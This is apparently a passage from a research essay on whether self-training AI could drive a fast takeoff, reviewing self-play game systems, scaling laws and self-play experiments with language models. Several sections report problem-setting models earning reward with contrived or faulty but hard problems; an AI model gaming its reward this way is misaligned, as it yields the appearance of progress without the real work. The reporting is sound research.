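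For the full game of Diplomacy, with conversation, Meta used human data again. Its agent Cicero used a language model pretrained on text from the internet and then trained on almost 13 million messages from more than 40,000 games. Cicero's planner learned partly by self-play, with a penalty for departing too far from human behaviour. In 40 games in an online league in 2022, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

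### Formal mathematics

In mathematics, the proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaProof, a system modelled on AlphaZero in which each "move" is a step in a proof. But self-play alone does not generate interesting problems for a mathematician to start from. This difficulty does not arise in a game, which always starts from the same position.

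Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe the human-written material used to train AlphaProof in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. They pretrained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then trained it on 300,000 steps from human-written proofs. For the main phase, they collected about a million problems in ordinary language, which a language model translated into some 80 million formal statements. Even a faulty translation was useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. From then on, it learned from its own attempts, which Lean checked.

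This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, or 4,000 chips running for 20 days. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated easier or more general variants and trained on those. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Experts translated the questions into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof spent two to three days on each of its solutions, far longer than the contestants had.

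AlphaProof did much better in some areas of mathematics than in others, even though its verifier, Lean, checks proofs in all of them equally strictly. With its largest computing budget, it solved about three quarters of past Olympiad problems in number theory and algebra but only a fifth of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. A forecast based only on the presence of a verifier would have missed this difference.

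In 2026 language models moved beyond competition problems and settled several famous open questions in mathematics. Language models are first trained on human text, so these results do not count as successes for training without human examples.

### Why hours of training follow decades of research

The table compares the six cases. "Passing people" means beating the best human players, or a program that had already done so.

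| Field and system | Human input removed | Verifier | Time from start of training to passing people | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go: AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Example games and hand-designed features | Rules of Go | 36 hours or less | 11 years since the invention of its type of search |
| Chess: AlphaZero, 2017 | Example games, opening books and hand-written evaluations | Rules of chess | Under 4 hours | 67 years since Claude Shannon's paper on computer chess |
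| Shogi: AlphaZero, 2017 | The same as in chess | Rules of shogi | Under 2 hours | At least 16 years of self-play research |
| StarCraft II: AlphaStar, 2019 | Only part of the examples | Result of the match | Above 99.8% of players after 44 days, but not shown to beat the best | About 10 years of competitions between programs |
| Seven-player Diplomacy: Cicero, 2022 | Only part of the examples | Final score | Top 10% of a league, but not shown to beat the best | 3 years since the first deep-learning agent |
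| Olympiad mathematics: AlphaProof, 2024 | Most example proofs, but not the problems | Lean | Silver-medal score, below the best contestants | Decades of work on proof checkers |

AlphaZero passed Stockfish at chess after four hours of training, the most striking figure in the table, but that time depended heavily on how many chips DeepMind had. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games and another 64 to train the network. A single TPU would have needed more than two years to generate the same games. If the games were spread evenly over the training run, AlphaZero had played about 19 million by the time it passed Stockfish, whereas somebody who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000.

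Machines had already passed people at chess twenty years before AlphaZero, when Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. AlphaZero needed four hours of training to overtake another chess program.

Training without human games was an old idea. Silver and colleagues list earlier chess programs that learned by playing, including NeuroChess from 1995, which won 13% of its games against an ordinary chess program. A later program, Meep, started from random settings and learned by self-play to beat human international masters, but it relied on features that people had designed. In Go, two earlier self-play programs reached only a weak amateur level. By 2017 researchers had developed better image-recognition networks and a better search method, and Google had made faster chips. DeepMind also used a preliminary run to help choose some of AlphaGo Zero's search settings, which AlphaZero reused.

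Training time doesn't include the years people spend finding a method that works. In 1995, knowing that the final run would take four hours would have barely helped anyone predict when self-play would master chess, because the missing ideas and chips took another 22 years to arrive. For the same reason, a short training run is weak evidence for a fast takeoff. A takeoff driven by the research loop would have to shorten those decades of research, since the final run was already short.

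### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that AlphaGo Zero favoured his side of the debate with Hanson. "Foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff. He took Hanson to expect that no single laboratory would race ahead, because each would need accumulated knowledge and parts from many companies. But DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, simplified the program, and got a stronger player.

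Yudkowsky also stressed how fast Go programs had improved. Within about two years, they had gone from never having beaten a professional to being far stronger than any person, and no program had improved its own design. He concluded that progress can look like a very fast takeoff even without self-improvement. He accepted that Go is a closed system well suited to self-play and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI, but noted that people had needed centuries to learn the game in that same closed system.

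Hanson replied that the debate was about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer scientists have long had simple tools that beat people at narrow tasks, such as sorting a list, and AlphaGo Zero was an impressive addition to them. In his experience, though, most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, and one more tool would not change that. He thought the complexity of the strongest broad systems would be better evidence.

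Later results support Yudkowsky's view that simple, general methods are powerful. AlphaZero extended the result to two more games within two months. Large language models are the broadest AI systems so far, and their central design is quite simple. Each is a single large network that learns mostly by predicting text. The simplicity of such broad systems counts against Hanson's view by the standard he proposed.

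Hanson was closer to right about accumulated knowledge. Outside Go, chess and shogi, the strongest systems covered here all started from human examples, and language models get much of their breadth from human writing. Cicero and AlphaProof also look more like the combinations he described. Cicero joined a language model to a planner and several filters that discarded bad messages, and AlphaProof needed a separate model to translate its problems. Yudkowsky's argument from speed is the hardest to judge, because people did all the research behind those two years of progress in Go. That progress shows that a field can move very fast once the right methods exist, but not what happens when AI starts to find the methods.

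### What the quickly passed fields have in common

Go, chess and shogi share several features that made training without human examples unusually effective:

- The rules are exact and complete, and a computer can simulate them in a fraction of a second.
- Every game ends in a result that no person has to judge.
- There are two players with opposed interests, so a program never has to learn the habits of human partners.
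- The opponent improves together with the program, which keeps the practice at about the right difficulty.
- All games start from the same position, so play itself generates every situation worth practising.

Players of these games also see the whole board and choose from a manageable number of moves. Both features help, but DORA's success at two-player Diplomacy suggests that a small number of moves isn't necessary. AlphaProof had exact rules and a perfect way to check its proofs, but it still needed people to supply problems.

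Silver and Hassabis hoped in 2017 that similar techniques would help with protein folding, which means predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind later made a breakthrough on this problem with AlphaFold, but it learned from protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades. No computer could simulate folding quickly and accurately enough to replace those measurements.

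AI research shares at least one of these features, since a program can score the result of a training run. But AlphaGo Zero finished a practice game in a couple of minutes, while a large training run can take months.

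## Experiments in which gains follow a predictable curve

DeepMind found out by running AlphaZero how long it needed to overtake the best chess program. To forecast such a result, researchers need to know how ability grows with computing power. Small games are the least expensive place to measure this.

### Small boards and large ones

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) uses the game Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Hex can be played on a board of any size, so Jones could vary the difficulty of the problem as well as the amount of training. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and had the snapshots play one another.

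On every board, the best strength achievable with a given amount of compute stayed near random play at first, then rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and levelled off at perfect play. During the rise, ten times the compute added about 500 Elo points, so a player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two games in three. Each additional row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. If that pattern continued, a 12×12 board would need 7³ = 343 times as much compute as a 9×9 board.

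Jones then fitted the curve to the smaller boards alone and used it to predict the results on larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and adding more small boards to the fit quickly reduced their error. Jones had also wondered whether strength would jump if a network suddenly learned a key idea, but found no jumps. Hex has very simple rules, however, and Jones warned that other games might behave differently.

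Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago. They gave each agent a strength γ, defined so that an agent of strength γ₁ scores on average γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂) against one of strength γ₂, with a draw counting as half a win. In both games, strength grew as a power of training compute,

γ ∝ *C*^0.55,

until the agents came close to perfect play. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies strength by 10^0.55, or about 3.5, and the better-trained agent scores 78%. In Hex, the same advantage in compute would bring a score of about 95%. The training method was much the same, so the difference may come from the games or from the design of the networks. Either way, nobody could have read the Connect Four exponent off the Hex results.

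The trend also broke in Oware, a traditional game of moving seeds between pits, where the largest networks played worse than medium-sized ones. Neumann and Gros first suspected that the format in which the program described the board was the cause. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), they found the same reversal in checkers and proposed another cause. Most games branch out as they go on, so any particular late position is rare. But Oware and checkers games tend to converge on a fairly small set of endings, which therefore appear often in the training data. The largest networks got better at these endings and worse at the early positions, which matter more for winning. A curve fitted to the smaller networks would not have predicted this reversal.

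In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained agents on two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax, and used small runs to predict the results of runs with up to 100 times the compute. They criticized earlier studies of this kind for not testing whether their laws could predict new results, although Jones did test forecasts on larger boards.

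The forecasts worked when the team rated the agents on a version of the Elo scale, in which two agents play the same set of levels and the one with the higher score wins. They did not work for the average score itself, because a game's designer may attach a large reward to one step and almost none to the next. The same training run can therefore look predictable or unpredictable depending on the measure. In Craftax, the best network size did not rise steadily with compute, although the overall trend was accurate enough to guide a record-setting run. Zheng and colleagues concluded that researchers should not expect a scaling law in every environment.

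### A model that writes its own training data

It was an open question whether any of the breadth that language models get from human writing could come from self-play instead. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, started with two small networks, a generator and a learner, both set to random values. Neither ever trained on natural data. Each round of training has four steps:

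1. The generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language, which has eight basic instructions and ten abbreviations for common combinations of them. Any string of these symbols runs without an error.
2. A computer runs the programs, and each one outputs a sequence of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255).
3. The learner predicts each byte from the ones before it, and training adjusts it just as in ordinary pretraining.
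4. The generator receives a reward for each program, and training makes highly rewarded kinds of program more likely.

The language can express any computation, so in principle the generator can produce any pattern that a computer can. But almost all programs are useless for training, so the method depends on a reward that picks out the useful ones.

Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output the learner found hard to predict. But a program can print random bytes, which stay hard forever and teach nothing. They therefore reward programs that extend what the learner has already been learning. Training on a program's output would push the learner's parameters in some direction, called the gradient. Over the second half of training so far, the parameters have also moved in some overall direction. The reward is

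*r* = |⟨∇*L*(*y*), *P*(θ_past − θ_now)⟩|,

where ∇*L*(*y*) is the gradient for the output *y*, θ_now and θ_past are the learner's parameters now and halfway through training so far, and *P* rescales each parameter as the training algorithm does. The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which is large when two long arrows lie along the same line. If the learner has already mastered a pattern, its gradient is close to zero. If the output is noise, the gradient points somewhere unrelated to past progress. Both earn little. When the team reversed the sign of the reward, the learner ended up predicting web text worse than blind guessing would.

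To test the learner, the team gave it text, images, speech, melodies, DNA, computer code and formal proofs, all converted into bytes. They measured its loss in bits per byte, on which blind guessing scores 8. As the compute spent on self-play increased, the loss on each kind of data followed

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A*·*C*^(−α),

where *E* is the floor, *A* sets the size of the gap above it, and α sets how fast the gap closes. Ten times the compute multiplies the gap by 10^(−α). The table gives the fitted exponents and what they imply.

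| Type of data | α | Part of the gap removed by ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve the gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Python code | 0.113 | 23% | 460 times |
| Web text | 0.123 | 25% | 280 times |
| Formal proofs | 0.129 | 26% | 220 times |
| Images | 0.145 | 28% | 120 times |
| Melodies | 0.249 | 44% | 16 times |
| Speech (8-bit) | 0.260 | 45% | 14 times |
| DNA | 0.435 | 63% | 5 times |

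Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the loss on web text is 4 bits per byte and the floor is 2. Ten times the compute shrinks the gap from 2 to 1.51, so the loss falls to 3.51. A hundred times the compute brings it to 3.14, and a thousand times to 2.86. The improvements shrink from 0.49 to 0.37 to 0.28, and each takes ten times as much compute as the one before. A training loop that follows this law improves predictably, but it slows down unless somebody keeps multiplying its compute.

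The exponents are roughly as high as published ones for models trained directly on natural data. For text, those range from 0.048 to 0.099, below the 0.123 from self-play. Training on text still gives better results, because the exponent only measures how fast a model approaches the lowest loss it can reach, and that loss is higher for a model that has never seen any text. In one of the team's smaller experiments, networks with a million parameters reached 5.34 bits per byte on web text, which is better than guessing but far from fluent.

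Cowsik and colleagues explain the higher floor by dividing what a model learns into two kinds. Universal structure, such as copying, repetition and nesting, appears in many kinds of data. Contingent information, such as the name of a country's capital, is particular to our world. Self-play can supply only universal structure, because no amount of computation will reveal an arbitrary fact. They cautiously suggest that universal structure may also account for an important part of what ordinary models gain from more text.

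### How much of the gain comes from self-play

The team tested whether the learner would do just as well on programs from a source that picked instructions at random and never adapted to the learner. This source could produce every program that the generator could, but the learner's loss fell much more slowly with it. For the million-parameter networks, the loss on melodies was 7.09 bits per byte with random programs and 2.20 with self-play.

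The programs help explain the difference. By round 512, the generator had written some that output Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. The team found no such programs among 164 million random ones, as many as the generator would write in over 100,000 rounds.

Self-play compared less favorably with a hand-designed source, the output of random grammars, which has the nested structure of sentences. Networks trained on this output did better than the self-play networks on text and code, but much worse on images, music and speech. So, at least at this scale, people who know what a model will be used for can still choose better training data than the generator produces.

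Self-play also reduced the amount of natural data needed in later training. A model that started from the self-play network needed 320 million tokens of audio to finish learning, compared with 496 million for one that started from random weights. By the end, though, the difference in loss had narrowed considerably, and the comparison excludes the compute spent on self-play.

Every network in these experiments had fewer than 25 million parameters, while commercial language models are thousands of times larger. The curves also describe runs the team had already completed, so nobody yet knows whether the curves would correctly predict a much larger run.

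The process also involved some human input. The team tried several rewards before choosing one, and picked settings such as the learning rate by checking the loss on web text and DNA. No network trained on that data, but the choice of settings carried some information about it, which may have helped the DNA result a little. The DNA files also use only eight of the 256 possible byte values, and a model that learned only this would cut its loss from 8 bits to 3.

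### The S-shaped law for reinforcement learning

When companies use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason, people usually supply the problems and a verifier marks the answers. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour) to test whether the gains from this kind of training are predictable. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and kept another 1,000 for testing. At regular intervals the model made 16 attempts at each test problem, and the pass rate was the share of attempts that were correct.

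A pass rate cannot go above 1, so it has to level off eventually. The team fitted the curve

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*).

*R*₀ is the starting pass rate and *A* is the ceiling. *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply it improves around that point. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The next table shows the curve's values for *B* = 1.7, which the team found for its longest run.

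| Compute, as a multiple of *C*_mid | Share of the total gain |
|---:|---:|
| ¼ | 9% |
| ½ | 24% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 4 | 91% |
| 8 | 97% |

For that run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the results up to 50,000 GPU-hours, which gave a pass-rate ceiling of 0.645. They then continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the pass rate followed the forecast closely. An ordinary power law fitted to the same early results put the ceiling at 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem every time. To estimate the error, they repeated a smaller run three times. The ceilings differed from their average by at most 0.015, and they suggest a margin of error of 0.02.

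This forecast of where progress would stop is impressive, but the test was less demanding than it sounds. *C*_mid was about 10,900 GPU-hours, so by the team's formula the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run could add at most about three percentage points. The test on a larger model was similar. The team fitted the curve to the first 16,000 hours and forecast the next 29,000, during which the model went from about 90% of its total gain to 98%. Such a forecast would be very useful to a company deciding whether to pay for another 50,000 hours. Predicting the ceiling from the steep part of the curve would be harder and more informative about takeoff.

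The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. The team saw gains on a separate mathematics competition too, but they fitted their law to problems like those used in training.

### Tests of the law in 2026

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) covers the earlier part of the curve. Most of its runs never got near a ceiling, and within their range each tenfold increase in compute added the same amount to the reward. This agrees with the S-shaped law, whose middle is nearly straight. A model's pretraining also helped predict the size of this increase, so a developer could estimate the gain from reinforcement learning before starting it.

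A straight line can closely match an S-curve over a long range and then diverge from it. In the table above, doubling compute from ½ to 1 adds 26 percentage points, and so does doubling it from 1 to 2. Someone who saw only those three results might extend the line and expect 102% of the total gain after the next doubling, whereas the S-curve gives 91%.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) could not tell from early results whether a straight line or an S-curve would better predict later ones. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics with some coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps of training, then continued to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. Both formulas matched the early results almost perfectly. After step 200, the copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer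 to the straight line, while the copy also trained on coding levelled off as the S-curve predicts.

The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but much less so for coding and planning. The average hides large changes in individual skills. Training two models on the same mathematics problems often improved one model's results in another subject and worsened the other's. A curve fitted to mathematics results is therefore not enough to forecast general ability, because it does not show whether the model is also improving at law or biology.

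### Predicting skills from loss

The gap between a smooth average and uneven skills is even larger in pretraining, because loss is averaged over billions of tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any particular skill. A model could learn to multiply, for example, with hardly any effect on its average loss.

Some apparent jumps come from how tasks are scored. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model has to get all of them right. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step it completes the task 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. The score jumps even though the underlying skill improves steadily. Measuring the steps separately would make such a jump predictable.

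However, better measures help only up to a point. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Performance on other tasks stayed flat and then jumped, got worse with size, or got worse before it got better.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) gives a reason why some jumps are hard to predict. It describes earlier work in which researchers trained several models of the same size that differed only in their random starting values. On many tasks, some models succeeded reliably and others failed completely, and larger models were more likely to succeed. The new study examined Pythia, a family of public language models with snapshots saved throughout training, and found that skills also appeared abruptly during training, when the network learned which earlier words to attend to. For such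 a skill, the best available forecast may be the probability that a model of a given size will have it.

Models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities once they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. If a skill appeared at a loss of 2.1 in one model, a developer can therefore expect it at about 2.1 in the next. Researchers can also predict the loss on one kind of text from the loss on another, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes work that did this for runs with about twenty times the compute. But researchers can't link a skill to a loss until they have seen the skill appear once, so these methods are little help with the skills that matter most for takeoff, which no model has yet shown.

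*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) looks inside the network for an early sign that a skill is about to emerge. When a passage repeats, a language model can learn to find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next. Before it can do this, parts of the network have to learn to keep track of the previous token. In five sets of Pythia models, this precursor had grown to about ten times its starting level while the copying skill was still almost absent, and the skill had appeared by the next snapshot. In four of the five sets, the precursor gave an earlier warning than the loss did.

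This is good evidence that a skill can appear suddenly and still be predictable. But researchers knew what to look for because they had already worked out how networks copy. It is much harder to identify the precursor of a skill like choosing a promising experiment. All five sets also acquired the copying skill at the same point, after about 2.1 billion tokens, so they are closer to one test than to five.

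Self-play has the same gap between loss and ability. Neumann and Gros tested their Connect Four agents on positions labelled by a perfect player. Larger agents won more games but were barely better at predicting the winner from a given position, so their loss on that prediction reflected little of their improvement in play.

### Each method has its own curve

A scaling law describes one fixed method, and Khatri and colleagues found that even small changes in method could move the whole curve. In one comparison, using more precise numbers in the calculations of the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a score that the old curve implied no amount of compute could reach. Letting the model write longer answers slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling of their final method from 0.61 to about 0.645.

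A curve also gives little warning that training will break down. When the team tried a method based on the one the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had used for its reasoning models, training became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. A growing share of the model's answers were exceeding the length limit, which the team recommends monitoring as a warning sign of instability. The S-shaped law therefore describes methods that stay stable, and researchers have to run a method for some time to learn whether it is stable.

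In the research loop, progress would depend on how often AI systems found changes like the more precise last layer and how far each one moved the curve. A scaling law fitted to the old method can't predict either. Scaling laws could still reduce the compute an AI agent needs to search for such changes, as they did for Khatri and colleagues, who compared their candidate methods in runs of at most 16,000 GPU-hours, less than a sixth of the longest run, and used the fitted curves to decide which was worth scaling up.

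## Experiments in which self-training stalls

The S-shaped law describes training on problems that people supplied, and a model eventually learns most of what it can from them. A model that writes its own problems could in principle keep improving for longer, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself. In most experiments so far, though, language models trained this way have improved for a few rounds and then levelled off, and some have ended up worse than they started.

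### How a model sets its own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built each of the Absolute Zero Reasoner's programming puzzles from a program, an input and the program's output for that input. As proposer, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program on the input to get the output. As solver, it sees part of the puzzle and has to predict the output, find an input that gives a particular output, or write a program that fits several examples. Python also checks the answer, so the grade doesn't depend on the model's own judgement.

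If the solver succeeds in a fraction *s* of its attempts, the proposer's reward is 1 − *s*, or zero if *s* is 0 or 1. For example, the reward is 0.875 for a puzzle that the solver gets right in one of eight attempts, and 0.25 for one that it gets right in six of eight.

With this method, a coding model with 7 billion parameters raised its average score on mathematics and programming tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparable model that trained on human-selected problems scored 1.8 points lower. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 for one with 14 billion. On puzzles like those used in training, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the larger two kept improving.

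The team calls this training with "zero data" because the only example it supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. But the training started from a pretrained model, and the gain depended heavily on which one. The same method added only 3.2 points to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, went further and removed the outside check. They started with two copies of a model. One, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, answers each question ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. If a share *p* of the answers agree with it, the Challenger earns

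1 − 2|*p* − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. The reward is largest when half the answers agree. The Solver then trains on questions where three to seven of its ten answers agreed, and earns a reward each time it gives the majority answer. This can work because wrong answers tend to differ from one another while right ones coincide. But if the Solver usually makes the same mistake, training reinforces the mistake.

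A model with 4 billion parameters gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests over three rounds, then got sharply worse in the fourth. One with 0.6 billion peaked after the first round. Larger models took longer to decline, but all of them eventually did. As the questions got harder, the share of majority answers that were right fell from 79% to 63% in three rounds. Wrong answers can't be the whole explanation, because in a separate check the smallest model began to decline when 71% of its training answers were right, while the largest was still improving at 49%.

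Later studies ran R-Zero for longer. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), accuracy peaked in the fourth of 15 rounds and fell clearly from the ninth onward. In *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model scored 11.57 points below its starting level after ten rounds.

Li and colleagues traced part of the decline to faulty questions, which lacked a necessary condition or contradicted themselves. They had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, check 200 questions from each of the first five rounds. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero's filter made this worse, since only 28% of the questions that passed it in the fifth round were valid. Faulty questions tend to produce conflicting answers, which R-Zero treats as a sign of useful difficulty. To test whether the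 faulty questions did harm, the team trained the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. The model scored 46.5% on mathematics tests when 507 faulty questions were left in and 49.9% when they were repaired.

### Adding a guide

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play on a larger scale. They argue that earlier systems levelled off because the problem-setter learned to earn its reward with problems that were difficult but useless. The goal of their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, is to prove as many as possible of a fixed set of 3,323 mathematical statements written for the proof checker Lean. Most of these statements started as ordinary problems from school, competition or undergraduate mathematics.

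Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model with 7 billion parameters that had already trained extensively on Lean, take the roles of Conjecturer, Solver and Guide. Each round has four steps:

1. For every target that the Solver has not yet proved, the Conjecturer writes an easier, related statement.
2. The Solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new statement, and Lean checks the proofs.
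3. The Guide rates each new statement for its relevance to the target and its simplicity.
4. Training makes the Solver's correct proofs more likely, but only for problems that it solves at most half the time. It also makes the Conjecturer more likely to write highly rewarded statements.

The Conjecturer's reward is (1 − *s*) × *g*, where *s* is the share of successful attempts and *g* is the Guide's rating. The reward is zero if every attempt fails or if the statement is among the easiest 30% in the round. The rating is

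*g* = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

with relevance from 0 to 5, complexity from 0 to 4, and redundancy equal to 1 if the statement includes unnecessary assumptions. It drops to zero if complexity is 3 or more. A statement with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundancy gets a rating of 6. If the Solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5.

The team fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of targets that the Solver had proved at least once. The curve levels off at 67.1%, which is 7% higher than the limit for the best version of ordinary reinforcement learning, which practised only on the targets. When the team refitted the curve to random halves of the data, its limit typically varied by about 1.1%, so the advantage is much larger than the error of the fit. The Solver passed the limit for ordinary reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds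 of self-play.

After 6.3 million generations, the model had proved more targets than a version almost a hundred times larger, with 671 billion parameters, proved in four attempts at each (pass@4). But the smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target by then and had trained on the problems used in the comparison, so it might still do worse than the larger model on new ones. Self-play raised the limit on how many targets the model could prove, although the fitted curve implies that about a third would remain unproved however long training continued.

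The team then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Without the Guide, over 80% of the Conjecturer's statements had contrived conclusions that joined several claims with "or", compared with under 10% of the targets. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The Solver could prove more of these statements, so it had more to practise on, but it proved fewer targets. The asymptote fell only to 65.5%, a drop not much larger than the error of the fit. The Guide clearly improved the problems, but its effect on the asymptote is less certain.

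When the Conjecturer also stopped seeing the unsolved targets, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The Conjecturer still wrote many problems of suitable difficulty, so that alone does not make a problem worth practising. In another test, the team froze the Conjecturer, much as AlphaProof used a fixed model to write variants of hard problems. The Solver quickly mastered the statements that the frozen Conjecturer could write, which left fewer useful problems to practise on. This version beat ordinary reinforcement learning but did worse than versions in which the Conjecturer kept learning, even the one without a Guide.

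People still supplied the targets and the idea of what makes a good problem. Bailey and colleagues read the problems from a long trial run, noted their flaws and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalize those flaws. They expect that the hardest targets will need a Guide that also learns, because the kind of problem that helps the Solver will change as it improves.

### When checking is no easier than answering

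A model can learn from its own grades only if it is better at recognizing right answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this advantage, which they call the generation–verification gap. A model answers each question 128 times, rates its own answers and keeps those with high ratings. The gap is then

gap = accuracy of the kept answers − accuracy of all the answers.

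If 40% of all the answers are right but 52% of the kept answers are right, the gap is 12 points. Training on the kept answers should bring the model to about 52%. If the gap is zero, the ratings contain nothing for the model to learn.

Song and colleagues also divided the gap by the room left for improvement, here 12/60 = 20%. With some ways of rating answers, this relative gap grew steadily with the logarithm of pretraining compute, so developers might be able to predict it for larger models. The smallest models had no gap.

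The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions, a model with 72 billion parameters was right 41% of the time but had a gap of less than one point, because checking an answer takes the same facts as producing it. The same model solved only 9% of small sudoku puzzles but had a gap of 17 points, because the solutions are much easier to check than to find. Smaller models in its family couldn't check the solutions reliably, and their gaps were close to zero.

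When the team repeated the process, the gap almost vanished within two or three rounds, about equally fast in models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar limit in puzzles about which characters are lying. A model with 4 billion parameters taught itself to do better on puzzles with two or three characters, but without the true answers it struggled to progress to puzzles with six to eight.

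A training loop avoids this limit when its grades contain information that the model lacks, as grades from Lean and Python do. A stronger model can also provide such grades. Song and colleagues found that the gap grew with the ability of the model doing the checking. But the company with the strongest model has no stronger model to grade its outputs.

### Loss of variety

Reinforcement learning makes successful answers more common and other answers rarer. When Bailey and colleagues trained their Solver with a widely used learning rule called CISPO, it soon gave nearly the same answer each time it tried a problem. It then proved each new statement on every attempt or on none, and the Conjecturer gets no reward in either case. With CISPO, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The Solver's answers stayed varied and the Conjecturer kept learning under a different rule,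 which trained the Solver only on correct proofs of harder problems.

Models that write the training problems can also get stuck on a few types of question. In R-Zero's fifth round, three types made up 59.5% of the sample that Li and colleagues examined. R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares only the wording, so it split the most common type into 22 groups and hardly penalized it. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that the penalty also works only within a single batch, so the Challenger can return to the same kinds of question in later rounds.

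In Li and colleagues' own method, R-Quest, a model compares each question with eight others from its batch and rejects it if any of them poses the same kind of task. If a share *p* of the batch poses the same kind of task as a given question, that question passes with a probability of about (1 − *p*)⁸, which is 43% when *p* is 10% and 6% when *p* is 30%. R-Quest also trains the Solver to reject faulty questions. After ten rounds, the model was 5.75 points above its starting level, its best result in any round.

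Variety therefore lasts longer when the system measures it by the task and the learning rule preserves it. But the system did not do this entirely alone, because the Solver learned to spot faulty questions from examples that GPT-5.6 Sol had labelled. R-Quest also prevented the decline without keeping up its early pace. Its best result in the first five rounds was already 5.47 points above the starting level, and the next five rounds added only about 0.3 points.

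Outside examples also help models write more varied queries. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, asked several leading models to write 1,000 queries each and estimated how many distinct kinds these contained. Without examples, the model with the most varied queries produced the equivalent of 12 kinds. With examples drawn from across an existing collection of instructions, the number rose to 29.

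### Model collapse

If a model repeatedly trains on its own output without a filter, it loses whatever it rarely produces and keeps its errors. Researchers call this model collapse. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 sentences, and a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The phrase has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of appearing in none of them. A successor that trains only on those sentences cannot learn it, and no later round will bring it back.

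Song and colleagues cite earlier studies that found such degradation, and describe a reliable verifier as one of the most effective ways to prevent it. A verifier removes wrong answers, but it can't restore right ones that the model no longer produces. In the example, adding the original human text to every round would restore the phrase. Avoiding collapse may therefore require both a good verifier and a continuing supply of outside material.

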